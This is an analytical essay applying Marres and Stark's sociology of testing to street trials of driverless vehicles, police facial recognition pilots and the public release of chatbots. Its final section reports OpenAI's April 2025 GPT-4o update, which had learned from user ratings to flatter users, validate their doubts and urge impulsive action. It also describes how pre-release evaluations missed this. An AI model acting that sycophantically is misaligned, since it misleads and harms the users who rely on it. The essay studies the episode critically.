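# Marres and Stark's Sociology of Testing and the Public Deployment of AI

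## What Marres and Stark argued about testing in society

Sociologists of testing study how people test things, persons and institutions, including who sets up a test, why people believe the result, and how the test affects those who live with it. Early studies dealt with trials of missiles, electric cars and other machines. In *Put to the Test* (2020), Noortje Marres and David Stark argued that the field had to change because testing had changed. They argued that engineers now equip streets, phones and websites to record and influence what people do, which puts social life itself to the test, rather than simply moving tests from the laboratory into society. Their argument has since become one way of thinking about artificial intelligence (AI), which companies and police forces often use in public while still finding out how it behaves.

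Marres and Stark are sociologists at the University of Warwick, and Stark also teaches at Columbia University. Their essay led a special issue of *The British Journal of Sociology* (2020). The issue also included articles on home pregnancy tests, field experiments in poor countries and China's social credit system, as well as Marres's *Co-existence or displacement* (2020), about driverless cars on British streets. Marres and Stark use the word "test" for any occasion on which the qualities of a thing, a person or an arrangement come into question and someone or something tries them out, whether or not anyone planned it. They count jam sessions and first dates as tests, as well as driving exams.

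### Two traditions

Scholars in science and technology studies, who examine how scientists and engineers work in practice, began studying testing in the 1980s to show that even the hardest engineering rests partly on social agreement. In 1989 Donald MacKenzie deliberately picked a difficult case, the test flights of American intercontinental missiles between California and the Marshall Islands, which engineers used to estimate the missiles' accuracy. A sceptic can always doubt such an estimate, because a wartime flight might go differently or the instruments might be off. Any check on the instruments is another test, open to the same doubts, a problem sociologists call the experimenter's regress. MacKenzie found that the doubting usually stops by convention, because accredited specialists share a sense of what counts as adequate testing.

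In 1993 Trevor Pinch gave the field its other main idea, that tests work by projection. If a scale model of a Boeing 747 wing performs well in a wind tunnel, engineers project that the real wing will perform well in flight. The wind tunnel is a proxy for real flight, and the inference is only as good as the likeness between the two. That likeness can be hard to achieve. Stark (2020), in *Testing and Being Tested in Pandemic Times*, retells John Downer's study of how the US Federal Aviation Administration checked that jet engines could survive hitting birds. The agency had chickens fired into the engines, and it tried frozen, unplucked and rubber birds, a few large ones and many small ones. Over time it gave up some realism for conditions it could repeat, because it mainly wanted to know whether a new engine did better or worse than its predecessors.

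For Stark, standing for something is only one part of testing. A test also stands out from ordinary events, as a courtroom trial or an audit does, and people watch to see whether whatever is being tested stands up. Some tests don't stand for anything beyond themselves. When Angela Merkel told Germans in March 2020 that the coronavirus was testing their solidarity, the test was a real crisis rather than a model of a later one.

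The older tradition comes from 1920s Chicago, where the sociologist Robert Park and his colleagues, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, treated their city as a laboratory. Migrants, African Americans and "hobos" had landed in the same neighbourhoods and had to work out by trial and error how to live together. In a 1928 manual for students, Vivien Palmer pointed out that sociologists don't need to stage experiments because people are always running their own. So while science studies found that tests have social elements, the Chicago School found that people carry out tests as part of social life.

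Marres and Stark think both left something out. MacKenzie's article opens with the islanders whom the Pentagon had removed from Kwajalein and crowded onto a tiny island nearby, without a reliable water supply. Yet when he explains what is social about missile testing, he leaves the islanders out and discusses only agreement among specialists. Marres and Stark grant that this suited his purpose. They add that it is odd for sociology to focus on explaining why nobody challenges experts at a time when so many people do.

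The Chicago tradition studies streets and neighbourhoods, but it treats social life as inherently experimental. It therefore offers little help in understanding experts who bring in sensors and software to run experiments in which they can see and change far more than anyone around them. Researchers who study expert tests and everyday experiments separately will also miss the places where the two meet. When a company tests driverless cars on a street, the engineering test is also an exercise in public engagement, and an artist may join in uninvited. James Bridle, for example, once laid a ring of salt on the road to trap such a car.

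### Fallout and Facebook

Marres and Stark build their alternative from two stories, sixty years apart. On 16 July 1945, the United States exploded the first nuclear device, Trinity, in the New Mexico desert, and the army monitored radiation on the ground up to 200 miles away. That August, film from the Eastman Kodak Company in Rochester, New York, began to fog for no apparent reason. A Kodak physicist traced the fault to packing paper made from corn husks, and the husks to a farm in Indiana, about 1,300 miles from the test site according to the essay. The husks carried radioactive fallout, so Kodak had unintentionally measured the effects of the bomb.

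More deliberate measurements followed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of the weapons, started Project Gabriel in 1949 and Project Sunshine in 1953 to learn how many nuclear explosions the world could withstand. Its researchers also learned a good deal about ocean and air currents. After Sunshine's findings became public in 1957, the US Public Health Service began checking milk for strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that collects in bone. *Consumer Reports*, a magazine known for rating cars and household appliances, published its own milk tests in 1959.

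Nobody yet knew how much of the isotope was reaching people's bodies, because bone samples were hard to get. In December 1958 the Greater St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of citizens and scientists, asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth. Almost 15,000 arrived in the first year and more than 300,000 by 1970. Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, reported in *Science* in 1961 that teeth from children born in 1954 contained four times as much strontium-90 as teeth from those born in 1951. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, and President Kennedy telephoned Reiss to acknowledge the survey's part in the agreement. It is unclear how large that part was, and the historical work that Marres and Stark rely on treats the survey as one important moment in a longer campaign.

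Marres and Stark's main lesson is that sociologists should focus less on test results than on what a test leads to. A weapons test led to tests of film, milk, teeth, air currents and the credibility of federal agencies. They call such a set of different tests, each provoking others, an ecology of testing. It differs from the experimenter's regress, in which doubts about a measurement lead to more measurements of the same kind. A better instrument could not settle matters between an engineer who asks whether a bomb works and a mother who asks whether the milk is safe, because they care about different things. Marres and Stark argue that this is why tests so often raise new questions instead of settling matters. Joan Robinson's article in the special issue describes how a home pregnancy test gives a yes-or-no result about a woman's body and can then test her relations with her partner, her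 in-laws and her employer.

The study of the teeth also reversed the roles of tester and tested. The families of St. Louis, who had been unwitting subjects of the weapons programme, examined the agency that ran it. This was a counter-test, in which affected people or outsiders examine the tester or the effects of the original test. A counter-test is more than refusal or protest because it produces evidence. But this one could not protect families individually, because no one could opt out of fallout. Protecting one child meant protecting everyone, so the remedy had to be a ban.

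The other story begins with a Facebook personality quiz app run by Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell at the University of Cambridge. It scored people on five traits, such as openness and neuroticism. With colleagues, Kosinski and Stillwell then showed that people's Facebook "likes" could predict private facts about them, including sexual orientation and political views, without a quiz. In spring 2014 another researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, built a similar app and paid about 270,000 people a dollar each to install it and answer its questions. Through the access Facebook then gave outside apps, he collected between 50 and 87 million profiles, which the company Cambridge Analytica used for political campaigning.

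Counter-tests followed here too. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a Belgian mathematician, sent Facebook repeated formal requests for personal data to find out how the company handled it. After Kosinski published a neural network that he said could tell sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about things like glasses, beards and eyeshadow. They concluded that the network had picked up on how people present themselves in dating photographs.

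Marres and Stark draw a bleaker lesson from this case than from the baby teeth. After the scandal, Facebook tightened its rules for outside apps, and several research tools stopped working, including Netvizz, which academics had used to study the platform. This made later problems harder to expose. Marres and Stark describe counter-testing online as difficult and dominated by experts.

The contrast needs some care, because a physician ran the tooth survey and scientists helped found the committee behind it. The sharper difference seems to be where the evidence was. Anyone with a laboratory could find traces of fallout in milk and children's teeth, whereas the record of what Facebook did with people's data was on Facebook's machines. It had also become unclear how anyone could opt out, since a person could become a test subject just by appearing in someone else's contact list. Marres and Stark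 doubted that the European Union's new data protection law would amount to another test ban. They thought society was more likely to divide into zones, with more testing on a free platform, for example, than in a premium app.

### From tests in settings to testing the settings

Marres and Stark's central claim is that today's engineers "are testing the settings" in which people live, work and travel, whereas people usually picture a test as happening within a setting. The engineers change these surroundings, watch what follows, and change them again.

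Their main example is Waze, a navigation app that tracks traffic using data from its users' phones. When a jam is forming, the app routes most drivers around it but, according to Marres and Stark, deliberately sends a few unwitting drivers into it to measure how bad it is. Drivers can adjust the settings on the screen and ask for the fastest route, but the system controls the settings that matter and can override that request to take a measurement. Marres and Stark cite no source for the claim that Waze sends drivers into jams, so the example is a clear illustration of what a test of the settings would look like but weaker evidence of what Waze does.

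Marres and Stark call this road a test environment, a part of everyday life equipped to capture data on people, analyse it and feed changes back to them. The equipment may be as simple as a "smart" traffic light. Nobody at the roadside could see the whole test, because part of it takes place in a data centre.

Marres and Stark distinguish this from field tests and classical controlled experiments. In a field test, researchers find a suitable existing setting and try to observe it without disturbing it. They accept less control than they would have in a laboratory so that they can study the phenomenon in its real setting. Waze's engineers, as the essay describes them, don't face this trade-off, because they observe traffic only in order to steer it. In the classical controlled experiment, as Marres and Stark describe it, a phenomenon that appears only when someone rearranges the surroundings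 seems weak or fake. In a test environment, the engineers want the surroundings to change behaviour as much as possible.

Marres and Stark leave three questions open. The first is what "the social" now means, if the equipment that measures social life also partly shapes it. The second is whether Pinch's idea of the proxy still applies when a test happens in the very place it is about. The third is whether sociologists should dismiss what happens in test environments as artificial. They advise against this, and suggest asking what trust *becomes* on Facebook instead of what it *is* there.

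Marres has since made the same complaint about AI. In Marres and Sormani's *Testing 'AI'* (2023), a published conversation, she objects that when computer scientists say a language model grasps "context", they mean earlier words and images in its data and leave out the situations that arise among people once someone uses the model.

### How well the argument holds

Marres and Stark count both a jam session and a hydrogen bomb as tests, so it is fair to ask what the word excludes. They say they cast a broad net, and they begin with a line from Dewey to the effect that whatever exists is under test from its surroundings. In the abstract of the preprint, Stark and Marres (2020) defined a test more narrowly, as "an orchestrated attempt to reveal an entity's potentially unknown properties or capacities". The published abstract omits this sentence. The word "orchestrated" would not have fit the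 fogging of Kodak's film, which nobody planned.

There is a decent case for defining "test" broadly. Willem Schinkel's *State work and the testing concours of citizenship* (2020), another article in the special issue, deliberately applies the word to practices whether or not anyone planned them as tests. Its examples include border guards comparing faces with passports, Dutch officials deciding whether asylum seekers really are gay, and researchers measuring how "integrated" immigrants have become. People pass or fail these tests, and passing tends to lead to another one. A definition limited to announced tests would exclude most of these practices.

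Anders Blok's criticism of Marres's earlier book *Digital Sociology*, which recommends "interventionist" research, points to a problem with defining testing so broadly. In *Why (and how to) experiment with digital social data?*, Blok (2020) is sympathetic to the project but complains that Marres defines intervention so loosely that all social science risks qualifying, since every study interferes a little with what it studies. Blok would reserve "experiment" for the close observation of an object that the researcher can partly manipulate and partly contain, and would like scholars to separate the word's various senses. The complaint concerns researchers' methods, but it also applies to engineers' tests. If everything is a test, saying that a technology tests society means little more than saying that it affects society.

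"Testing the settings" is a much more useful idea than "test" because it excludes some cases. It requires someone to alter a setting, collect data there, analyse the data and feed the result back. A passport check is a test in Schinkel's sense but does not meet that standard. Nor does nuclear fallout, which changed everyone's surroundings without anyone adjusting anything in response to what people did. Marres and Stark loosen the requirement, though, by allowing that engineers may only aspire to influence behaviour. This matters in the case of Kogan's app, where they document data collection on an enormous scale and its use in campaigns but give no evidence that it changed how anyone voted. Anyone who applies the idea should find out whether the people running the test can steer behaviour or only hope to.

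The two stories establish that ecologies of testing and counter-tests occur. They cannot show that testing has changed since the 1950s either, because they differ in too much besides their dates. One concerns weapons and a government, the other psychology and a company. Marres and Stark hardly claim otherwise, since they call the stories materials to think with and say that they are neither cases nor tests of rival theories. Market research in the 1950s would be a fairer comparison with Facebook, but the essay discusses it only briefly. Marres and Stark note that focus groups took people out of everyday life for an hour or two. Shops did experiment with the height of their shelves, but the findings had to pass through several departments before anyone rearranged the goods. On a website, software can continuously test changes and act on the results while the customer is still on the page.

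That difference is real, though it looks more like one of speed and reach than a new logic. The contrast with the controlled experiment is especially shaky. Marres and Stark's examples of the new testing include the A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different groups of users and compares what they do. When the company assigns the groups at random, this is a controlled experiment. They also list the randomised trial, which is a controlled experiment too. Blok mentions a 2012 study of political mobilisation among 61 million Facebook users and asks why Marres has so little interest in controlled experiments of this sort. Laboratory scientists, too, have sometimes rearranged the surroundings to produce a phenomenon. The philosopher Ian Hacking, whom Blok cites, held that experiments in physics and chemistry are largely meant to create and stabilise new phenomena.

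Stark's own pandemic essay, from May 2020, suggests that testing in the real world does not fully do away with proxies. Stark writes there that all tests, so far as they are predictive, are proxies, "even so-called real world tests". That seems right. A company that tries a feature on some of its users this week is still guessing about the rest of them next month, and a car that copes with one city's streets may not cope with another's. Real-world testing changes where the test happens, but the tester still has to justify applying the results elsewhere. Marres later returned to the claim that such trials test society, and her answer in *Do automated vehicle trials test society?* (2025) was "a firm no and yes".

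## What studies of street and police trials of AI found

Marres and Stark argued that engineers now test the settings in which people live. Trials of AI are a good way to check this claim, because they put unfinished technology into a real setting for a limited, announced period. The two prominent kinds in Britain from 2016 were engineers' trials of driverless vehicles on city streets and police trials of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people.

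### Driverless cars behind fences

The British government helped pay for the vehicle trials, and their organisers described their aims in social terms. A 2015 government code of practice said that automated vehicles had to handle "many varied situations", so testing on private tracks would not be enough. The lead engineer of the GATEway project in Greenwich, London, told the *Financial Times* that the aim was for driverless vehicles to learn to "get along with city transport". Sociologists had complained since the 1980s that AI researchers ignored social life, a complaint that would no longer hold if the engineers could do what they said.

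Between February 2016 and November 2018, Marres and her colleagues visited vehicle trials in Greenwich, Milton Keynes and Coventry, as well as a car-industry test site in Nuneaton. She also studied the public documents. She found that the organisers had mostly arranged the streets to limit the vehicles' exposure to social life. In Coventry they fenced off a stretch of road in the city centre. In Greenwich the driverless shuttle had its own marked path, with a high blue fence and CCTV, and apparently it did not run when too many people were about. When Marres met a driverless pod on a footpath in Milton Keynes, a marshal asked her to get out of the way. She asked whether the pod was supposed to detect pedestrians, and the marshal replied that this ride was a demonstration with notable guests on board. Media embargoes kept several of the Coventry and Milton Keynes trials out of the news until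 they were over.

Marres accepts that many of the restrictions made technical sense, since a cautious engineer would fence off an unfinished car anyway. Her deeper objection is that the organisers set out to measure sharing the road as a skill that each vehicle has or lacks, such as spotting a cyclist and steering round her. Marres sees it as a relation between people who need different things from the same street and have to work out how to live with one another. In Nuneaton she watched a demonstration of a system that warns drivers of an approaching fire engine. She asked how drivers would make room together if only some of them had received the warning. After a few seconds, the demonstrator said his team assumed the system would be mandatory for all cars.

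GATEway's researchers did observe and survey pedestrians, map local attitudes and let passers-by ride the shuttle. But asking people what they think of a shuttle does not show how a street works once the shuttle is in it. Marres concluded that the trials, as designed, did not test society.

This complicates the idea of testing the settings, because the organisers in Greenwich and Coventry changed people's surroundings largely to keep people out of the machine's way rather than to see how they would respond.

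The trials still disturbed street life. Cyclists objected when the Greenwich shuttle took over a riverside bike lane, and the Pedestrian Liberation Front considered a formal complaint about driverless delivery vans in Woolwich. The organisers had promised co-existence, but Marres describes what happened as displacement. Both reports come from a single article in an engineering magazine, so they are evidence that some people objected, but provide little evidence of how many lost a route they used.

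Marres thinks a different protocol could bring such conflicts into the test, and in 2016 she tried one with designers and engineers at Warwick. They used a driving simulator with a 360-degree screen showing local roads. First they collected 662 tweets about driverless cars from accounts in and around Coventry and picked out 138 "issue terms", such as "car for the rich". Then they invited social researchers, designers, engineers and policy makers into the simulator to attach the issues, using sticky notes, to the car, the road and cardboard figures. One participant put a cardboard old lady in the back seat and suggested that a dashboard announcing "old lady on board" would stigmatise her. Another fixed a basket for roadkill to the front of the car.

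Marres says the experiment demonstrated that driverless vehicles elicit social dynamics such as stigmatisation, but that seems too strong, because the old lady in the experiment was a cardboard figure. The exercise shows that invited professionals can think of problems the street trials left out, which would help someone design a better trial. It doesn't show how people would treat one another on the road.

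### Keeping trouble out of the demonstration

The fences were also part of a performance. Marres and Sormani discuss how the organisers of AI demonstrations arrange what the public sees. Philippe Sormani's main example is the March 2016 match in Seoul between Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Viewers saw a room for the players and a room for the commentators, as at any professional match, but not the control room or the computers. In DeepMind's own documentary, a publicity manager says the AlphaGo laptop has to be hidden somewhere and puts it under the desk.

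AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and DeepMind's website said the program had taught the world "completely new knowledge". Sormani, an amateur player, replayed the move and found it powerful for reasons given in a 1979 Go book. An amateur's hindsight is weak evidence about what professionals should have seen, and AlphaGo did win the match. But the staging of the match still matters because it encouraged viewers to credit the program alone, when its play also depended on engineers, hardware and a man to place the stones.

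Streets are harder to control than a hotel room. Sormani and Jakub Mlynář also studied a trial of a driverless shuttle in Switzerland. A passenger was praising how easily the shuttle got through narrow places when it stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, and the operator said it did this every time. Sormani suggests asking how people set up the real world so that they can test AI there without an emergency or accident while everything still looks normal.

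Marres connects this with the "scenarios" that kept coming up in her conversations with British vehicle engineers. A scenario is a fully specified event, such as a child on a bike or a birthday cake falling out of a van. She contrasts it with a situation, in which people are unsure what is going on or how to continue. Engineers can check whether a car brakes for the child, but it is harder to write a specification for a case she takes from the researcher Jack Stilgoe, in which a San Francisco police officer walked round a badly parked driverless car and found nobody to fine.

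Sormani only partly agrees with Marres. She says that the Coventry trial broke down the social life of the street, and he answers that a disrupted situation is still a social one. Marcus Burkhardt, a member of their audience, asked why the evidence for such problems always came down to anecdotes. Marres called this an excellent question and agreed that researchers need ways to study situations at scale. Observation of this kind is good for showing how a trial differs from its publicity, but it can't show how often a shuttle stops for no reason or how often anyone gets hurt.

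### Facial recognition in four places

Police trials produced more figures than street trials, though fewer than one might expect. In live facial recognition, software measures each face that passes a camera, compares it with the faces on a watchlist and raises an alert when the likeness exceeds a set threshold. European police forces tested this technology in at least four places between 2016 and 2020.

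| Trial | People scanned | Consent | Measure of success | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2016–2019, ten operations | Everyone who passed the cameras, about 18,260 faces | None; police relied on their common-law powers | Finding wanted people, plus deterrence and public reassurance; no threshold set beforehand | 10 correct matches in 27 encounters with officers; no count of missed suspects |
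| South Wales, 2017–2020, 69 operations | Crowds at football matches, concerts and an anti-arms protest, among other events | None; police relied on their common-law powers | "Overall utility" | Correct and false alerts only; no count of missed suspects |
| Berlin, 2017–2018, one railway station | 312 volunteers in the first phase and 201 in the second, plus some other passengers | Volunteers signed up; signs showed others how to avoid the cameras | "Efficiency", which the interior ministry did not define | 80% according to the ministry; 12% to 65.8% according to a later analysis |
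| Nice, 2019, three days at the Carnival | Eight volunteers who supplied photographs, plus visitors who chose the camera entrance | Volunteers agreed; signs informed other visitors | The tool's "relevance" to citizens' safety | The city declared a success, on a very small sample |

The choice between volunteers and real suspects largely determined what each force could learn. Measuring the software's accuracy requires knowing how often it misses a person on the list. Berlin's volunteers carried transmitters that showed when they passed a camera, so the police could count the misses. In London and South Wales, nobody knew how many wanted people had walked past unnoticed. London's 10 out of 27 is therefore the share of encounters in which officers had the right person, not a measure of the software's accuracy. The missing information also made it hard to check for racial bias. Without volunteers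 to state their ethnicity, the police guessed the ethnicity of the people the software flagged.

Trials with real suspects could in principle answer a different question, whether the cameras help the police catch the people they are looking for. But both British forces kept a large group of officers near the cameras, ready to stop anyone who triggered an alert. Ordinary patrols don't have that support, so the trials were, in Pinch's terms, a doubtful proxy for everyday policing. The locations could be odd too. In Stratford, east London, the police put the cameras at a shopping centre, although senior local officers attributed much of the crime that worried them to homeless people, who rarely went there.

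London's police also varied the size of the watchlist between trials, from 42 to 2,401 people, which makes the results hard to compare. Most of the arrests came after they enlarged the list. A longer list makes both correct and false matches more likely. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the same make of software at its recommended setting. It found about one false match per 60,000 people with a list of 1,000 faces, and one per 6,000 with a list of 10,000.

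The two main evaluations of the London trials reached very different conclusions. The National Physical Laboratory's 2020 report, which the police had commissioned, concluded that the technology would help stop dangerous offenders and make London safer. It also said that the use of resources compared favourably with that of police manhunts. The comparison is poor because it leaves out the cost of the equipment and because a manhunt pursues one very dangerous person, while these watchlists included people wanted for all sorts of reasons. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who observed trials independently, reported in 2019 that the police had barely informed or consulted local people. They also recorded a false alert in which five plain-clothes officers converged on a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street before realising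 that the software was wrong.

Legal scholars who compared the four trials have proposed three duties for anyone who tests AI in public, two of them taken from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. One is an epistemic duty: testers should say beforehand what they want to find out and what would count as success, then use a method that can give a reliable answer. Berlin came closest to meeting it, though its ministry left "efficiency" undefined. Nice's trial could hardly support a general conclusion because it used eight volunteers, one in disguise and another with a 40-year-old photograph.

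The ethical duty to protect people from harm normally requires their informed consent. Berlin's volunteers had agreed to take part and received gift cards, but they did not know that their transmitters also recorded speed and temperature. Other passengers could easily have missed the stickers on the ground that marked the camera area. In London's first few trials, passers-by had no way round the cameras until the data protection regulator and civil society groups insisted on one.

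The third duty is to obey the law, including the law on privacy and discrimination. Edward Bridges, a privacy campaigner, took South Wales Police to court, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that its use of facial recognition cameras had been unlawful. The force had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and had assessed the risks to privacy badly. It had also accepted the manufacturer's assurances about the diversity of the training data without evidence, and so had not done enough to find out whether the software discriminated. The court did not forbid police facial recognition altogether, and the police went on using it.

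These duties can conflict. A trial with volunteers is easier to measure and to justify legally, but it can't show what happens when an officer stops a stranger because of an alert. Finding that out requires exposing strangers to being stopped. The legal scholars conclude that police should not search for real suspects in a trial until someone has assessed the legal dangers and put safeguards in place. That seems right, particularly because none of the four forces had explicitly aimed to measure the harm the cameras might do.

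### Who gets to judge

The legal scholars mainly want better trials, but Marres doubts that society can judge a technology through trials of this kind. In *How Tech Trials Put Society to the Test* (2025), she examines cases including street tests of automated vehicles and police pilots of facial recognition. She argues that trials turn society into a testing ground while "dismantl[ing] the conditions" for evaluating technology from the standpoint of social life.

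In London, for example, some people turned away when they saw the cameras, which they had every right to do. Officers took this as a sign that the technology was disrupting crime, or as grounds for suspicion, even though briefings in Stratford had told them that avoiding the cameras was not suspicious in itself. In Romford the police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he tried to cover his face. If avoiding the cameras counts as evidence that they work, people in the street have no way to register an objection within the trial.

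"Dismantle" is still too strong as a general description, because Bridges could challenge the same trials in court and Fussey and Murray could observe them. These were counter-tests, and they produced much of what the public knows about police facial recognition. In *Beyond the Lab*, Marres makes a similar point about driverless cars. She notes that the AI in transport systems is often invisible, whereas a street test puts it in public view, and that citizen journalists reported on the vehicles in Coventry. Her "no and yes" about the West Midlands trials reflects the same tension, since she holds that they also serve as tests of society despite their social deficits.

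The two approaches involve different requirements for a trial. If Berlin's police had obtained everyone's full consent and published a well-defined error rate, they would have gone a long way towards meeting the three duties, but passengers would still have had no say in whether stations should use facial recognition. Discussion in a simulator, however, would not have revealed that London's officers had the wrong person in 17 of 27 encounters. Sound measurement probably has to come first, because people can't judge a technology well if nobody knows how often it fails. But nobody has to act on the results. In January 2020 London's police announced that they would use facial recognition permanently, without referring to the findings of their own trials. In the same month the German interior ministry decided not to install it in stations and airports for the time being.

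### After the trials

Once a trial ends, the equipment may stay in the street unnoticed. In *Reciprocity Deficits*, Taylor, Marres and colleagues (2025) explored what people make of it. In 2024 they used guided walks, map-making and interviews with small groups of recruited participants in Cambridge, Coventry, Edinburgh and London, and in Logan, Australia. In Edinburgh they also put a large black box on the pavement and invited passers-by to write down their responses.

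Participants often couldn't tell what the equipment did or whom it was for. In Coventry, where boxes on lampposts supported the testing of automated vehicles, one participant said that the devices "communicate with elsewhere". In Cambridge, the notice about a sensor hung at standing eye level, where a wheelchair user could not read it. Taylor and colleagues describe a reciprocity deficit, in which sensors monitor people who can't monitor them in return and who see little benefit from the data. The idea draws on Jane Jacobs, who wrote in 1961 that city streets depend on people casually keeping an eye on one another. Participants were critical but also saw possible uses, and some in London imagined lights and crossings that would adapt to people with poor sight.

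The study can't show how widespread these feelings are, because the groups were small and the researchers had asked them to look for AI. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear whether a camera or billboard uses AI. Some of the complaints, such as those about card readers, would apply equally to older technology.

The most telling case is Logan, where Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tested home deliveries. Many residents were excited that a big technology company had chosen their relatively disadvantaged city, and they happily ordered coffee by drone from local shops. After the trial, Wing turned to large chains such as the supermarket Coles, and the small shops disappeared from the service. The service that residents had tried and liked was therefore different from the one Wing went on to run.

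## Whether releasing a general-purpose AI model is an experiment on the public

Unlike a police pilot or a street test, a chatbot that can help with almost any task involving text has no set place or end date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. That March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which asked companies to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Whether releasing a general-purpose model is an experiment on the public depends on what "experiment" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

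### Three meanings of "experiment"

In a loose sense, introducing any technology into society is an experiment if nobody knows what its effects will be. Philosophers and sociologists have used the word this way for decades, mainly to urge society to learn from what happens. ChatGPT clearly qualifies, as did the telephone. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, sets this sense aside and cites critics who think it makes the word too broad to be useful. Blok made a similar complaint about Marres's use of "intervention".

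An experiment in the strict sense requires researchers who deliberately study people, or study a technology as people use it. This is close to what Joost Mollen, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls real-world research. Someone has to be trying to learn, but there need not be a control group or a hypothesis. New York City's public schools did this when they tried out language models for lesson planning. In the dissertation *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen also counts A/B tests on online platforms as real-world research.

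An experiment in Marres and Stark's sense requires a test environment, with equipment that feeds changes back to the people it monitors. A sociologist who interviews a hundred ChatGPT users is doing research in the strict sense but does not change the setting. An app that automatically adjusts itself to its users could meet their standard even if nobody had a research question.

These differences matter because people who call AI an experiment usually want the ethical rules for experiments to apply. Linnet Taylor makes this case in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. After the Nazi medical experiments and the US Public Health Service's four-decade Tuskegee syphilis study, bioethicists wrote rules for research on people, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979. Taylor argues that generative AI is an experiment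 on people without any such check, while much regulation makes individuals responsible for their own safety.

Taylor's examples include students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers who file briefs citing cases it made up. These are real problems, but they make the release an experiment only in the loose sense, because nobody released ChatGPT to study cheating. The medical rules are for researchers with a procedure and identifiable subjects. Taylor's comparison would be more convincing if it were applied to a company that was deliberately learning from its users, and OpenAI has described such a case in some detail.

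### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

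OpenAI had checked the update before releasing it. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and treated the results as "a proxy for how useful our model is". These generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it, they seemed to like it. Finally, expert testers on the staff talked to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

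The company trusted good numbers over a vague unease, a decision it has since called wrong. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered that decision the biggest mistake in the affair.

The A/B test numbers were less independent than they looked, because the test judged the update by the same kind of user rating that had been used to train it. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training, which made the model more likely to give the kind of answer that users had rated highly. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If training has taught a model to please people, their ratings are a poor way to find out what went wrong.

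After the release, OpenAI's staff watched how people used the new version, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI says it also realised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Offline tests could not easily reveal this change, because it was in how people used the chatbot.

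OpenAI may not have needed a full release to discover the sycophancy. It had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it hadn't made their work part of its pre-launch checks. A decent test for sycophancy might have caught the problem, and OpenAI promised to add one.

The A/B test of the update was an experiment in the strict sense, since OpenAI gave some people a new version to see how they responded. The full release is a borderline case, because OpenAI was launching a product and watching for trouble, as a drug company does once a medicine is on sale. Mollen counts this kind of monitoring as real-world research, but a stricter definition would exclude it.

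The update fits Marres and Stark's sense best. This extends their argument, since they wrote before ChatGPT existed and OpenAI does not use their terms. OpenAI collects ratings and records of use from ChatGPT, analyses them, and uses the results to shape the model that people talk to next. The cycle has no obvious end. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Marres and Stark compared such continuous testing with cancer trials whose protocols stay open even after researchers have published the results.

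The case also differs from Marres and Stark's account of Waze, in which the engineers control the settings that matter. At OpenAI, users' ratings helped to push the model in a direction the engineers did not want. The users weren't in control either, since someone who rates a kind answer highly isn't asking for a chatbot that flatters everybody. OpenAI's accounts show that feedback changed the chatbot, but they give no figures for how many people acted on its encouragement, so they don't show how much it affected users.

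### The case for learning by releasing

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment, and explained why it uses it in a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, and it held back its early model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", and that gradual release will also "give society time to adapt to changes".

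Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the theme in *Our principles* in April 2026. He traced the strategy back to GPT-2, according to the technology news site The Decoder. He thought the fears about GPT-2 had turned out to be overblown, but that the episode had taught the company to release its models step by step. He also promised, "We will learn quickly and course-correct", a line from which TechRadar took its headline.

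Mollen argues, without relying on OpenAI's word, that laboratory tests are not enough. Standard tests cover only the abilities that somebody thought to look for. Good results may not carry over to a school or an office, and it is unclear whether a score for "fairness" measures fairness. Some effects, such as lost jobs, don't show up in a test of the model at all. Forecasting runs into the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change early on, when people know least about what it will do. Van de Poel, whose argument Mollen takes up, therefore favours introducing a technology on a small scale and watching it closely, so that people can notice harm early and correct it more easily.

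The GPT-4o update gives this argument some support. OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the change within days. Mollen had doubted that developers could redesign language models in response to particular harms, as they might redesign a toaster, and thought that monitoring might at best lead to a recall. The reversal was more or less a recall. But OpenAI had released the update to a service with 500 million weekly users, which is not a small introduction, after a smaller A/B test had given misleading results.

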